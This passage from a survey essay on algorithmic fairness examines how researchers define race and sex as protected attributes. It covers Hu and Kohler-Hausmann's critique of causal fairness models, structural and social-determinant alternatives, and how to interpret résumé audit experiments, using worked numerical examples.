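*(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (Chien, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a later count of 139 papers, published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT and a second conference, AIES. Of these papers, 89.7 percent did not define the labels they used for attributes such as race, gender and age. Authors rarely said whether the labels came from the people themselves or from an observer. "Black/White" was again the most common way to divide people by race. This count is only partly independent confirmation,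 because its sample overlaps with the earlier one. But *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) found the same preference for two categories in research on language software, where authors most often inferred race from names or from words such as "black" and "white".

Another count covers more recent years and many more papers, but in less depth. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 254 papers that focus on race, of which 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without naming a group. Abstracts have little room for definitions, so we can't tell from this count whether the papers themselves have become more careful.

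Many authors now know the criticism but face practical limits in responding to it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how language models represent race, acknowledges that racial categories are socially constructed and vary across cultures. Its clinical analysis still uses three groups (white, Asian and Black) because the only suitable dataset had too few people in any other group.

### Replacing race with race-like groups

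Benthall and Haynes want to go further than better documentation. They think a designer faces a dilemma, because a system that ignores race will learn the existing inequality and repeat it, while a system that uses racial labels, even for a good purpose, reinforces categories that exist to rank people. They describe race as a cycle in which people assign races to bodies and then sort those bodies into separate neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. The groups then get different opportunities, and the resulting inequality makes the categories look real.

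They propose to interrupt the cycle by finding the separated groups directly, without asking anyone's race:

1. Collect yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up these facts for each small area, or tract, and put the totals on a common scale, for example as shares of residents.
3. Apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that here finds the weighted combination of features that varies most between tracts.
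4. Give each person a score with these weights and split people into two groups at a threshold. The result serves as the protected attribute A in an ordinary fairness metric.

In an invented town with four tracts, the share of residents with dark skin is 90, 80, 20 and 10 percent, and the share with low incomes is 60, 60, 40 and 40 percent. The technique gives dark skin a weight of about 0.96 and low income a weight of about 0.27, because skin colour varies more between the tracts. A dark-skinned person with a high income scores 0.96 and a light-skinned person with a low income scores 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 divides the town by skin colour. If the two sets of percentages were swapped, the technique would divide the town by income, and an employer there who turned away dark-skinned applicants would be much harder to catch.

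Hanna and colleagues like that this method fits its measure to a particular inequality, but they reject it as a replacement for racial categories. People already sort each other by race, and that sorting has power over their lives, so a substitute leaves out what needs measuring. Groups based on where people live may also be of little use for studying courts, schools or employers, as the invented town illustrates. And people will probably read race-like groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results.

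An example from Benthall and Haynes's own paper supports this last objection. Facebook used to sort American users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with. It insisted that ethnic affinity was not race, but ProPublica found that advertisers could use it to keep groups such as African Americans from seeing housing ads.

Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested their method. They suggest checking whether its groups match people's recorded races, which would require the labels they hope to do without. If the two didn't match, the groups alone would not show whether the method had missed racial inequality or, as they hope, found a kind of discrimination nobody has recognised yet.

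### Measuring the structure itself

Another option is to measure the conditions people live in. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument that even a fair distribution may mean little if the underlying power relations stay the same. Kasirzadeh also co-wrote *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026), which turns this concern into a research programme.

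They define a social determinant as a condition, shaped largely by social forces, that people share because they live in the same place or belong to the same institution. If the condition is an average over the people in an area, the area's boundaries must not depend on the residents' traits. School funding per pupil in a zip code area qualifies, but the zip code itself does not, because it is only a label and "one cannot improve a zip code".

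Tang and colleagues leave the race column as it is and represent the social structure in other columns. They still define a sensitive attribute such as race as "an intrinsic attribute of the individual", a view that Hanna and colleagues reject.

Their data show how much people with the same race and gender label can differ between areas. In California, the median income of African American women in 2023 was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Part of this gap follows from how the areas were ranked, since the deprivation index measures socioeconomic disadvantage. The medical data avoid that problem. In about 54,000 breast screening records from one US healthcare system, white women in poor areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to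 both.

Tang and colleagues then simulated what would happen if women in the poor region had their first screening as early as women in the rich one. In the simulation, early detections rose about 7 percent, from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The researchers do not claim that this shows what causes the delay.

### How a quota can create new injustice

The formal argument concerns a selective college that reserves places for applicants from an underrepresented minority. Applicants live in either a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. Scores are higher in the rich region, but within each region they do not depend on race. The injustice is that a non-minority applicant from the poor region may need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region.

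Let F(q) be the share of a region's applicants who score at least as well as some level q. The theorem in Tang and colleagues says that this injustice is certain unless

$$\max_q \frac{F^{\text{rich}}(q)}{F^{\text{poor}}(q)} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{admission rate of minority applicants}}{\text{admission rate of other applicants}}$$

(Their right-hand side is a longer expression in the size of the quota, which simplifies to this ratio.)

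Suppose 200 minority applicants and 800 others compete for 100 places at a college. The college reserves 30 places for minority applicants instead of the proportional 20. It then admits 15 percent of minority applicants (30 of 200) and 8.75 percent of the others (70 of 800), a ratio of 1.71. Suppose also that it admits each group at these rates in both regions.

If the share of applicants above any given score is never more than 1.5 times as large in the rich region as in the poor region, applicants from the poor region are certain to face the injustice of needing a better score. At most 13.1 percent of the rich region's applicants reach the score that 8.75 percent of the poor region's applicants reach, so the college must set a lower cut-off to admit the top 15 percent of the rich region. But if the rich region's share at that score is three times as large, about 26 percent of its applicants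 reach it. The cut-off for its top 15 percent is then higher, and applicants from the poor region no longer need the better score.

A wide gap between the regions can therefore prevent this injustice, and narrowing the gap can cause it. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, and it arises only if cut-offs can differ by region. With one cut-off for each group, a quota above the proportional number always gives non-minority applicants the higher cut-off, however unequal the regions are.

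A more serious weakness is the assumption that race makes no difference within a region. Tang and colleagues adopt it to reject the idea that race determines ability, but acknowledge that it leaves out discrimination inside schools. Research by Raj Chetty and colleagues, which Benthall and Haynes cite, suggests that this omission matters. Black children in the United States are less likely to rise above their parents' income level than white children from similar families on the same city block and in the same school, and the gap comes entirely from boys. Although this evidence concerns income and not test scores, if minority applicants in the rich region face obstacles that their neighbours don't, a lower cut-off may compensate for those obstacles rather than create a new injustice. The theorem is also about quotas, so it is not an argument against using race labels just to measure a gap.

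### Who bears the burden

Structural measures still need group labels to show who is worse off. Tang and colleagues list the racial composition of a zip code area as a social determinant, and calculating it requires knowing the residents' races. They also propose a metric, Social Determinant Parity, that compares outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation. A lender could satisfy this metric while treating Black applicants worse in every area.

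Consider two invented lenders, each with 100 white and 100 Black applicants, half of all applicants living in a rich district and half in a poor one:

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Rich district approved | Poor district approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 64% | 46% | 55% | 55% |
| Lender 2 | 64% | 46% | 70% | 40% |

The first lender has equal numbers of white and Black applicants in each district and approves fewer of the Black applicants in both, but an audit by district shows nothing wrong. The second lender treats white and Black applicants alike within each district, but it approves a smaller share of applicants in the poor district, where 80 of its Black applicants and 20 of its white applicants live. An audit by race shows the same gap at both lenders, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

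Hanna and colleagues would accept keeping the race column here. They write that race "cannot and should not be done away with entirely", and they recommend collecting several measures of it where possible. Their argument is strongest against an auditor who has only that column and reads the 18-point gap as a fact about the applicants. An auditor who also has the district can see that the first lender has to change how it treats Black applicants, while the second has to explain why an address in the poor district counts against a borrower.

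## The view that causal models misdescribe what sex and race are

The two invented lenders had the same racial gap in approvals, but only the first treated Black applicants worse than white applicants from the same district. One way to describe the difference is to ask whether a refused Black applicant would have got the loan if he had been white and otherwise the same. Causal definitions of fairness express this question mathematically. Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, argue that the question makes sense only if a person's race could be changed while everything else about them stayed the same, and they think this is not possible for either race or sex.

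### Structural causal models and counterfactual fairness

A structural causal model is a set of equations, usually drawn as arrows between variables, for working out what would change if we set one variable to a new value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop these models, and *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) used them to define fairness. Its models consist of observed variables, background variables that no observed variable causes, and an equation for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes.

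In one example, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, U is a driver's aggressiveness, which the insurer can't observe, and X = U + A is the driver's preference for red.

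Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention, which replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x. This differs from observing that X equals x. Seeing that a car is red is evidence about how aggressive its driver is, but repainting a car red doesn't make its driver more aggressive.

Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 3. To find out what would have happened if this driver had belonged to another race, Kusner and colleagues follow three steps from Pearl:

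1. Abduction: use the observed facts to work out the background variables. Here U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Action: replace the value of A with 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A. Now X = 2 + 0 = 2.

An insurer that charges $100 per point of X would bill this driver $300, but only $200 in the counterfactual case. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if such a difference never arises. For every prediction y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute,

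$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{do(A=a)}=y \mid A=a, X=x) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{do(A=a')}=y \mid A=a, X=x)$$

The left side describes the person as he is, and the right side describes the same person with a different value of A. Both sides condition on the same observed facts because those facts are the evidence about U.

Charging $100 per point of U would satisfy the definition, since the bill would be $200 either way. But the insurer can calculate U only by subtracting A from X, so it has to know the driver's race. In general, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect, directly or through other variables. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that this approach makes explicit the assumptions behind our intuitions about fairness. In this example, the assumptions are written as equations, so a critic can identify which one they think is wrong.

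### Admissions at Berkeley

The standard example in this literature comes from a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments, the gap disappeared, and women were sometimes admitted at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants for each place.

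An invented university with two departments can reproduce both totals:

| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 240 | 144 (60%) | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| History | 160 | 32 (20%) | 250 | 50 (20%) |
| Both | 400 | 176 (44%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |

Pearl draws an arrow from sex to department choice, another from department choice to admission, and a third from sex straight to admission. If A is the applicant's sex, D the department and Y admission, the equations (without background variables) are D = f(A) and Y = g(A, D). The controlled direct effect of sex on admission to mathematics is

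$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid do(A=\text{female}), do(D=\text{maths})) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid do(A=\text{male}), do(D=\text{maths}))$$

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest imagining that everyone has to apply to mathematics, then comparing the admission rate when everyone has to put "female" on the form with the rate when everyone has to put "male". A related quantity, the natural direct effect, is calculated by letting people apply where they like and changing only the sex on the form. In the invented table both effects are zero, and the whole nine-point gap is an indirect effect through department choice. Pearl proposes treating the direct effect as intentional discrimination, so by his test this university did not discriminate.

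To conclude from the table that sex has no direct effect on admission, we have to assume that no unrecorded factor affects both department choice and admission. A fuller diagram by Pearl includes the applicants' aptitude, which nobody recorded. If the women who applied to mathematics were stronger than the men, equal admission rates could hide discrimination. Better data might solve this problem.

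We also have to assume modularity, which means that we can change one variable without changing the other mechanisms. Sending everyone to the mathematics department overrides the equation D = f(A), and the calculation is valid only if the department still uses the rule g to judge men and women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute this assumption, and more data about the applicants would not answer their objection.

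### The argument from modularity

Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who draws separate arrows from sex to department choice, career plans and admission claims that each arrow is a distinct mechanism, which could change while the others stayed the same.
2. This is possible only if sex is one thing and its supposed effects are other things. Sex must exist on its own as a trait of the individual, and it must keep its meaning in a world where men and women choose the same departments.
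3. But many of these "effects" partly make up what sex is as a social status. Part of what it is to be a woman or a man in our society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject and steer girls and boys towards different careers.
4. To change such facts is therefore to change what sex is.
5. So we can't assume that the remaining arrows would stay as they are, and the direct effect of sex, which depends on that assumption, is ill-defined.

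Users of causal models should accept the opening step, since it only restates modularity. The controversial claim is that the effects partly make up the status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann introduce it with religion, where they expect more readers to agree. Suppose a researcher draws "Catholic" as one node and belief in the resurrection, belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass as others. It seems wrong to draw the arrows in either direction between Catholicism and these beliefs and practices, because we can't say what Catholicism is without mentioning them. Modularity would also let the researcher replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple for all Catholics, and assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and was still connected in the same way to the pope and the sacraments.

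Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the relation here is constitutive, not causal. Causes come before their effects and exist separately from them, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. Constitutive relations hold at a single moment and explain what makes something the kind of thing it is. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom don't cause a water molecule, because together they are the molecule. Someone who asks "Why is John Catholic?" could want either kind of explanation. "His parents raised him that way" gives a cause, while "he believes the doctrines and goes to Mass" describes what his being Catholic consists of.

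Pearl replied to earlier critics of modularity that a model can include interventions nobody could physically carry out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that when we try to change one part of a social category, we get a different category whose effects we don't know, and that this difficulty is not physical.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or reject papal infallibility and still be Catholic. Their claim is about the category, and they say we care about data on individuals only for what they reveal about categories. But this concession weakens their argument about Berkeley's admissions. If one woman applies to mathematics instead of history, the subject's reputation stays the same, and we can still ask how the department would have treated her form if it had said "male". Their argument is much stronger against questions about whole populations. For example,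 they mention the question of what effect race would have if Black families had the same distribution of incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. In such a society, being Black would probably mean something different.

A defender of the diagram could also say that its node stands only for physical sex, which exists apart from anyone's choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong we call discrimination, because attached earlobes mean nothing in our society. If people with attached earlobes were generally steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different kind of act. So, they argue, the groups that anti-discrimination law protects must be more than sets of people who share a trait.

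The example shows that social facts explain why we object to decisions based on sex, but it does not show that these facts are part of what sex is. Societies have shunned people with leprosy, and this is a good reason to protect them from discrimination, but being shunned is not part of having leprosy. Someone could accept everything Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say about earlobes and still keep a node for physical sex, as long as they did not expect the diagram to explain why discrimination is wrong.

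### Race as a treatment

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already made a similar case about race. She writes that courts and social scientists usually equate discrimination with the "treatment effect of race", analogous to the effect of a drug in a trial. She thinks the common objection that no experimenter can change a person's race misses the point, because experimenters can change the signs of race. Résumé experiments change names, and in a 1984 comedy sketch Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man.

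Her own objection is that this approach reduces race to its signs. On a constructivist view, skin colour matters because slavery, segregation and immigration law gave it a meaning, and this meaning affects how people interpret everything else about a person. Two candidates who differ "only" in race are therefore not identical in other respects. She also calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. To identify discrimination, we therefore need an account of the practices that make up the category and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those practices.

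*Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Hu, Phenomenal World, 2019) illustrates this with names. Researchers send employers identical résumés under the names Greg and Jamal, but nobody does this with Katie and Claire. If employers did prefer Katies, we would see a strange effect of a name, not discrimination against Claires as a group. We interpret the result for Jamal differently because of what we already know about race.

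In *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020), Hu points out, without relying on any theory of race, that the size of a direct effect depends on which intermediate steps the researcher draws. Suppose Black workers earn $5 an hour less than white workers, and $3 of this gap comes from the labour market channelling them into worse-paid kinds of job. A researcher who draws one arrow from race to wages reports a direct effect of $5. Another, who adds a node for the kind of job, reports a direct effect of $2. If discrimination is the direct effect of race, the two researchers report different amounts of discrimination even though they agree about every causal fact.

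Either researcher can correctly reply that the two figures answer different questions, but choosing between them then requires a view about what counts as discrimination. A reader of *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (Jessica, 2023), a blog post about this debate, gave the example of an employer who bans afros and other high-volume hairstyles and would discipline a white employee with an afro too. If we hold hairstyle fixed, race has no direct effect, yet the rule burdens Black employees more. Another reader defended Pearl by saying that he was asking about the employer's intent, which is a separate question from disparity.

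Some newer methods also count indirect effects. They let the researcher mark each path from race to the decision as fair or unfair and cancel the effects along the unfair ones. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) considers Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school that is hostile to Black students. If he had been white, would he have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there (adjusting for that school's racial gap in grades), or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby (adjusting for the national gap)? Each gap is a real statistic, so causal facts alone do not tell us which to use.

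Counterfactual fairness has the same difficulty. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that before applying it, we must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Hu suspects that people adjust these choices until the results match the moral judgments they started with. If so, the causal model can help them express those judgments but gives them no independent reason to believe them.

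### When a correlate of race counts as race

If race consists partly of social facts, an algorithm that is not given the race column may still act on race. Hu (2024) defends this conclusion in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* with what she calls a thick constructivist account. On this account, to have a race is to occupy a certain social position because of physical traits such as skin colour, and a set of statistical regularities indicates what that position is. An algorithm that acts on the correlations that make up the position is therefore acting on race itself.

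The second invented lender approved a smaller share of applicants from the poor district, where most of its Black applicants lived. A causal model would treat the address as an intermediate step between race and refusal. But if living in segregated, poorer neighbourhoods is part of what it is to be Black in that country, Hu's account implies that the lender acted on race when it acted on the address.

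Hu's account could matter in US lending law, now that Regulation B no longer has an effects test. If courts accepted it, a borrower might argue that a lender who used her address had treated her differently because of race. She would still have to show that this treatment was wrongful. In their 2020 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that acting on sex is not always wrongful discrimination.

Hu's account also needs a way to separate the correlations that make up race from those that merely accompany it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, notes that a person's online purchases may be more closely correlated with race than their zip code is. A lender who predicted default from musical taste might affect Black borrowers as much as one who used addresses, but musical taste is less plausibly part of a social position.

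US courts haven't been consistent about what counts as a proxy for race either. The same article reports that they have treated location and ancestry as proxies, but not pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles closely associated with a race. It also criticises statistical techniques meant to remove the influence of race from all the other variables. These techniques assume that the race column is separate from its proxies, although officials have used such proxies to decide people's race. For example, when an appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether Bhagat Singh Thind was white, it described him as "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" and gave his place of birth.

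### What a prosecutor perceives

Many researchers avoid the question of what race is by studying the effect of perceived race. They don't imagine changing the defendant, only what the prosecutor believes about him. If Y is 1 when the prosecutor files charges, R is the race she perceives and X is everything else in the file, the average effect is

$$E[Y_i(R=\text{Black}, X=x) - Y_i(R=\text{white}, X=x)]$$

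Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what this R contains. On a "thin" view, the prosecutor perceives skin colour or ancestry. They defend a "thick" view, on which perceiving race activates beliefs and associations through which she interprets the rest of the file.

They illustrate this with an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows two audiences a woman waving a small stick and moving her lips. The woman has warts and a pointed hat for the first audience but not for the second. Her movements are identical, but the first audience sees a witch casting a spell and the second sees a lady talking to herself. It would be odd to describe this as the same act with the actor's status changed.

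Psychological studies suggest that race can work in a similar way. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report, Kunda and Thagard found that people are more likely to interpret a push as violent if the person pushing is Black. Freeman and colleagues found that clothing can also affect how people perceive race, as participants were more likely to classify someone in high-status clothing as white. These findings don't settle whether the interpretation is part of perceiving race or an effect that follows a moment later. Either way, the prosecutor can form different impressions from two files with the same contents.

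Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore propose replacing X in the formula with a variable that combines race and record, such as "a Black defendant's lack of prior arrests". The researcher still compares the same files and gets the same number, but we can conclude something different from it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues (2022), who found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when the charges at arrest, prior arrests and other details were the same. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had limited effects on charging, but noted that their estimate left out discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the earlier stages can't be set aside in this way, because unequal policing is part of what gives race its meaning for a prosecutor. A record with no arrests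 may be unexpected for a Black defendant and ordinary for a white one. Similarly, an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, makes only the white defendant seem out of place, even though the recorded location is the same for both.

Suppose police arrest Black residents twice as often as white residents for the same conduct, so that a Black defendant with two prior arrests has on average behaved like a white defendant with one. A prosecutor who charges everyone with two prior arrests at the same rate treats people with equal records alike, even though their conduct differed on average by race. Whether she discriminates depends on whether she ought to give equal treatment to equal records or to equal conduct, and we can't learn that from the charging rates. The same question arises from Kohler-Hausmann's finding, in other work, that white people arrested for misdemeanours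 were charged more often than Black people with similar records. Someone who thinks prosecutors should allow for unequal policing could reject the usual interpretation, which would be that this is discrimination against white people.

The 2024 paper is less sweeping than the 2020 paper. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that discrimination is an effect of race, and it holds that empirical tests of discrimination remain possible if researchers state what they think race is and which people deserve the same treatment. This position is easier to accept than the claim that direct effects are ill-defined, and it doesn't require anyone to give up causal models.

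### Which metrics the argument reaches

The argument from modularity applies most directly to metrics that separate the direct effect of race or sex from its indirect effects, because these hold some features fixed while changing others. It applies less directly to counterfactual fairness, which changes the protected attribute A and lets everything that depends on A change too, so it doesn't require us to imagine a woman without the social consequences of being one. But counterfactual fairness still treats A as a separate cause of those consequences, and it needs background variables, such as the aggressiveness of the red-car drivers, that would be the same whatever the person's race. If race affects what counts as aggressive driving, as it seems to affect what counts as a violent push, the insurer may not have such a variable.

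Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration involve no intervention, so the argument can't show that they are ill-defined. ProPublica's comparison of error rates, for example, can be made without assuming what would have happened to a defendant of another race. But the argument does affect the interpretation of these metrics. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, which for COMPAS means the same arrest record over two years. If police arrest Black residents more readily, two people with the same record may not have behaved alike, and anyone who uses the metric has to defend the choice to compare them. Demographic parity avoids this choice by comparing whole groups, but anyone who uses it has to assume that the groups should get favourable decisions at the same rate.

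### Constitutive diagrams in practice

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which would show how practices, beliefs and social relations make up a category. A researcher would use such a diagram to ask how the category's meaning would change if one of its elements changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that without such a diagram we can't properly debate whether a practice is discriminatory. But every diagram in their paper is causal, so it includes no constitutive diagram of sex or race.

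Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's remarks on Berkeley admissions suggest what a diagram of the status "woman" might contain. Lines would connect the status to facts such as fewer women than men applying to mathematics, admissions officers associating the subject with men, and families and schools encouraging girls to prefer other careers. An arrow in a causal diagram stands for an equation that data can help to estimate, but these lines have no equations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to decide which facts belong in the diagram, so researchers who disagreed about whether department choice is part of being a woman would have no agreed way to settle the question.

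Even if they agreed, they could not tell from the diagram whether Berkeley discriminated. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this, since they say the verdict must come from a moral theory. Defenders of causal models, including Mossé and colleagues, think a suitable causal model can represent constructed categories, which would reduce the need for a separate kind of diagram.

The proposal gives auditors a modest check. Before holding a variable fixed, an auditor would ask whether it is part of what makes the group disadvantaged. If it might be, she would report the gap both with and without the variable held fixed. At the invented university, she would report that women's admission rate was nine percentage points lower than men's and that the gap disappeared within departments. She would then have to ask why history, which most of the women chose, admitted only a fifth of its applicants while mathematics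 admitted three fifths.

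## The view that causal models can represent constructed categories

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also applies to résumé experiments, which many social scientists regard as the best evidence of discrimination. If race has no separate effect, it is unclear what these experiments measure.

The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, sending most employers two stronger and two weaker ones. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry names that are distinctively common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and gave the others names such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked them by asking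 people in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not think of them as Black names.

Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. This 50 percent advantage was about as large as the gain from eight additional years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for those with Black-sounding names, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance.

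Since the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. But they changed only the names of fictitious applicants, so employers might have reacted to something other than race, for instance by assuming that Latoya was poor and caring only about that. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by looking up what share of mothers of children with each name had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names associated with better-educated mothers should have done better. Within each of the four groups of names (Black and white, male and female), they did slightly worse, though with only nine names per group this could be chance.

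### Perceptions, sticks and signals

One answer is that the researchers changed the employer's perception of race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, recommend studying perceptions because researchers can change them and because they have a clear starting time. The starting time matters for deciding what to hold fixed. An applicant's schooling comes before the employer opens the letter and perceives their race, so researchers studying that perception can compare applicants with equal schooling. If researchers instead treat a person's race from birth as the cause, schooling may be one of its effects, and comparing people with equal schooling would then hide part of race's effect.

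But a model of hiring may need race as well as its perception. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that earlier discrimination may have left an applicant with fewer qualifications, which the current employer's perception of race can't have caused. He adds that we can conclude that a hiring committee discriminated without knowing who on it noticed the applicant's race, or when. Mossé and colleagues object that perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving their name and education, so modularity is as doubtful for the perception of race as for race itself.

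Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose that race consists of many elements, some of which researchers can change. A study can then expose people to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment did, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element. Wasow and Sen's lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), give surnames as an example of an element closely tied to race but changeable. About 90 percent of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, and 98 percent of those with the surname Yoder are white. The slides also report that an element's importance varies by country. In Haiti, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial and ethnic categories do, while in Guatemala the categories explain more.

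Weinberger objects that this account does not explain why the researchers chose the names they did. Replacing Greg with Geoffrey also changes an applicant's name, but it tests nothing about race.

Weinberger treats the name as a signal of race. Normally an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, but an employer could infer nothing about race from a name unconnected to it. So the researchers give the applicant a name he would plausibly have had if he belonged to the other race. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test doesn't show that authenticity is just a matter of how a painting is listed.

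The account also covers studies in which nobody changes the signal. Grogger and Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops in daylight than at night, this is evidence that officers take race into account.

Weinberger acknowledges that signals can be hard to isolate. After the first 2016 presidential debate, some academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. But people read a man's smile differently from a woman's, so this reaction is weak evidence that Clinton's gender had not hurt her. A better test might have the man smile less, and perhaps change his tone, posture and jokes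 too. Weinberger thinks that if the list of changes has no natural end, the claim that her gender caused the reaction no longer has a clear causal meaning.

Mossé and colleagues have a different worry. The signal account avoids the problem of modularity only if everything that could be part of race, including a person's university, neighbourhood and social position, is a mere signal of it. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, the thin view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Weinberger replies that something can be socially constructed without consisting of the signs by which people recognise it. This is convincing for names, since a Black man who changes his name from Jamal to Greg is still Black, but less convincing for social position, which thick constructionists consider part of race and not just evidence of it.

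### A bird that pecks at red

Mossé and colleagues instead say that the experiment can test the effect of race itself, even if race partly consists of names, schools and neighbourhoods. Their method is causal abstraction, which uses two causal models of the same situation, one more detailed than the other.

They explain it with a bird trained to peck at anything red. The detailed model records the exact shade of an object (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) and whether the bird pecks. The coarse model records only whether the object is red or blue and whether the bird pecks. A mapping, τ, translates the detailed model into the coarse one by sending crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

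On its own, a mapping is just a way of sorting, and someone could equally well group crimson with cyan. For the coarse model to count as an abstraction of the detailed one, the mapping must also be causally consistent. This means that changing the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the shade first and making the change in the coarse model. For every shade s,

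$$\Pr(\text{peck} \mid do(\text{Shade}=s)) = \Pr(\text{peck} \mid do(\text{Colour}=\tau(s)))$$

If the bird pecks at 90 percent of crimson objects, 90 percent of scarlet ones and no blue ones, the coarse model can assign 90 percent to red and zero to blue, and the equation holds for all four shades. If the bird instead pecks at only 50 percent of scarlet objects, no single figure for red is correct for both shades. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, where the average effect is close to nearly all the individual effects. An average of 88 percent would be a good summary of 90 and 86, but 70 would be too far from both 90 and 50.

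### From a change of résumé to a change of race

In hiring, race is the coarse variable, and a person's individual attributes and social relations are the detailed ones. A theory of race supplies the mapping from the detailed variables to the coarse one. The philosopher Charles Mills, for instance, names seven criteria by which people identify race: bodily appearance, ancestry, one's own awareness of that ancestry, the public's awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. A mapping based on his view would take a person's values for all seven and return a race.

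A second mapping represents the same person by their résumé alone. Mossé and colleagues treat this mapping as perfectly consistent because they assume the résumé contains everything that affects the employer's decision.

They then connect the two mappings:

1. Take two résumés that differ only in the name, Greg or Jamal.
2. For each résumé, consider all the people who could have sent it. They share what is on the page but differ in everything else.
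3. Find the most common race in each set of people. Here it is white for Greg's résumé and Black for Jamal's.
4. If both mappings are causally consistent, changing the race, changing the set of people and changing the résumé all have the same effect on callbacks.

In symbols,

$$\begin{aligned}&\Pr(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{white})) - \Pr(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Black}))\\ &= \Pr(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Greg's résumé})) - \Pr(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Jamal's résumé}))\end{aligned}$$

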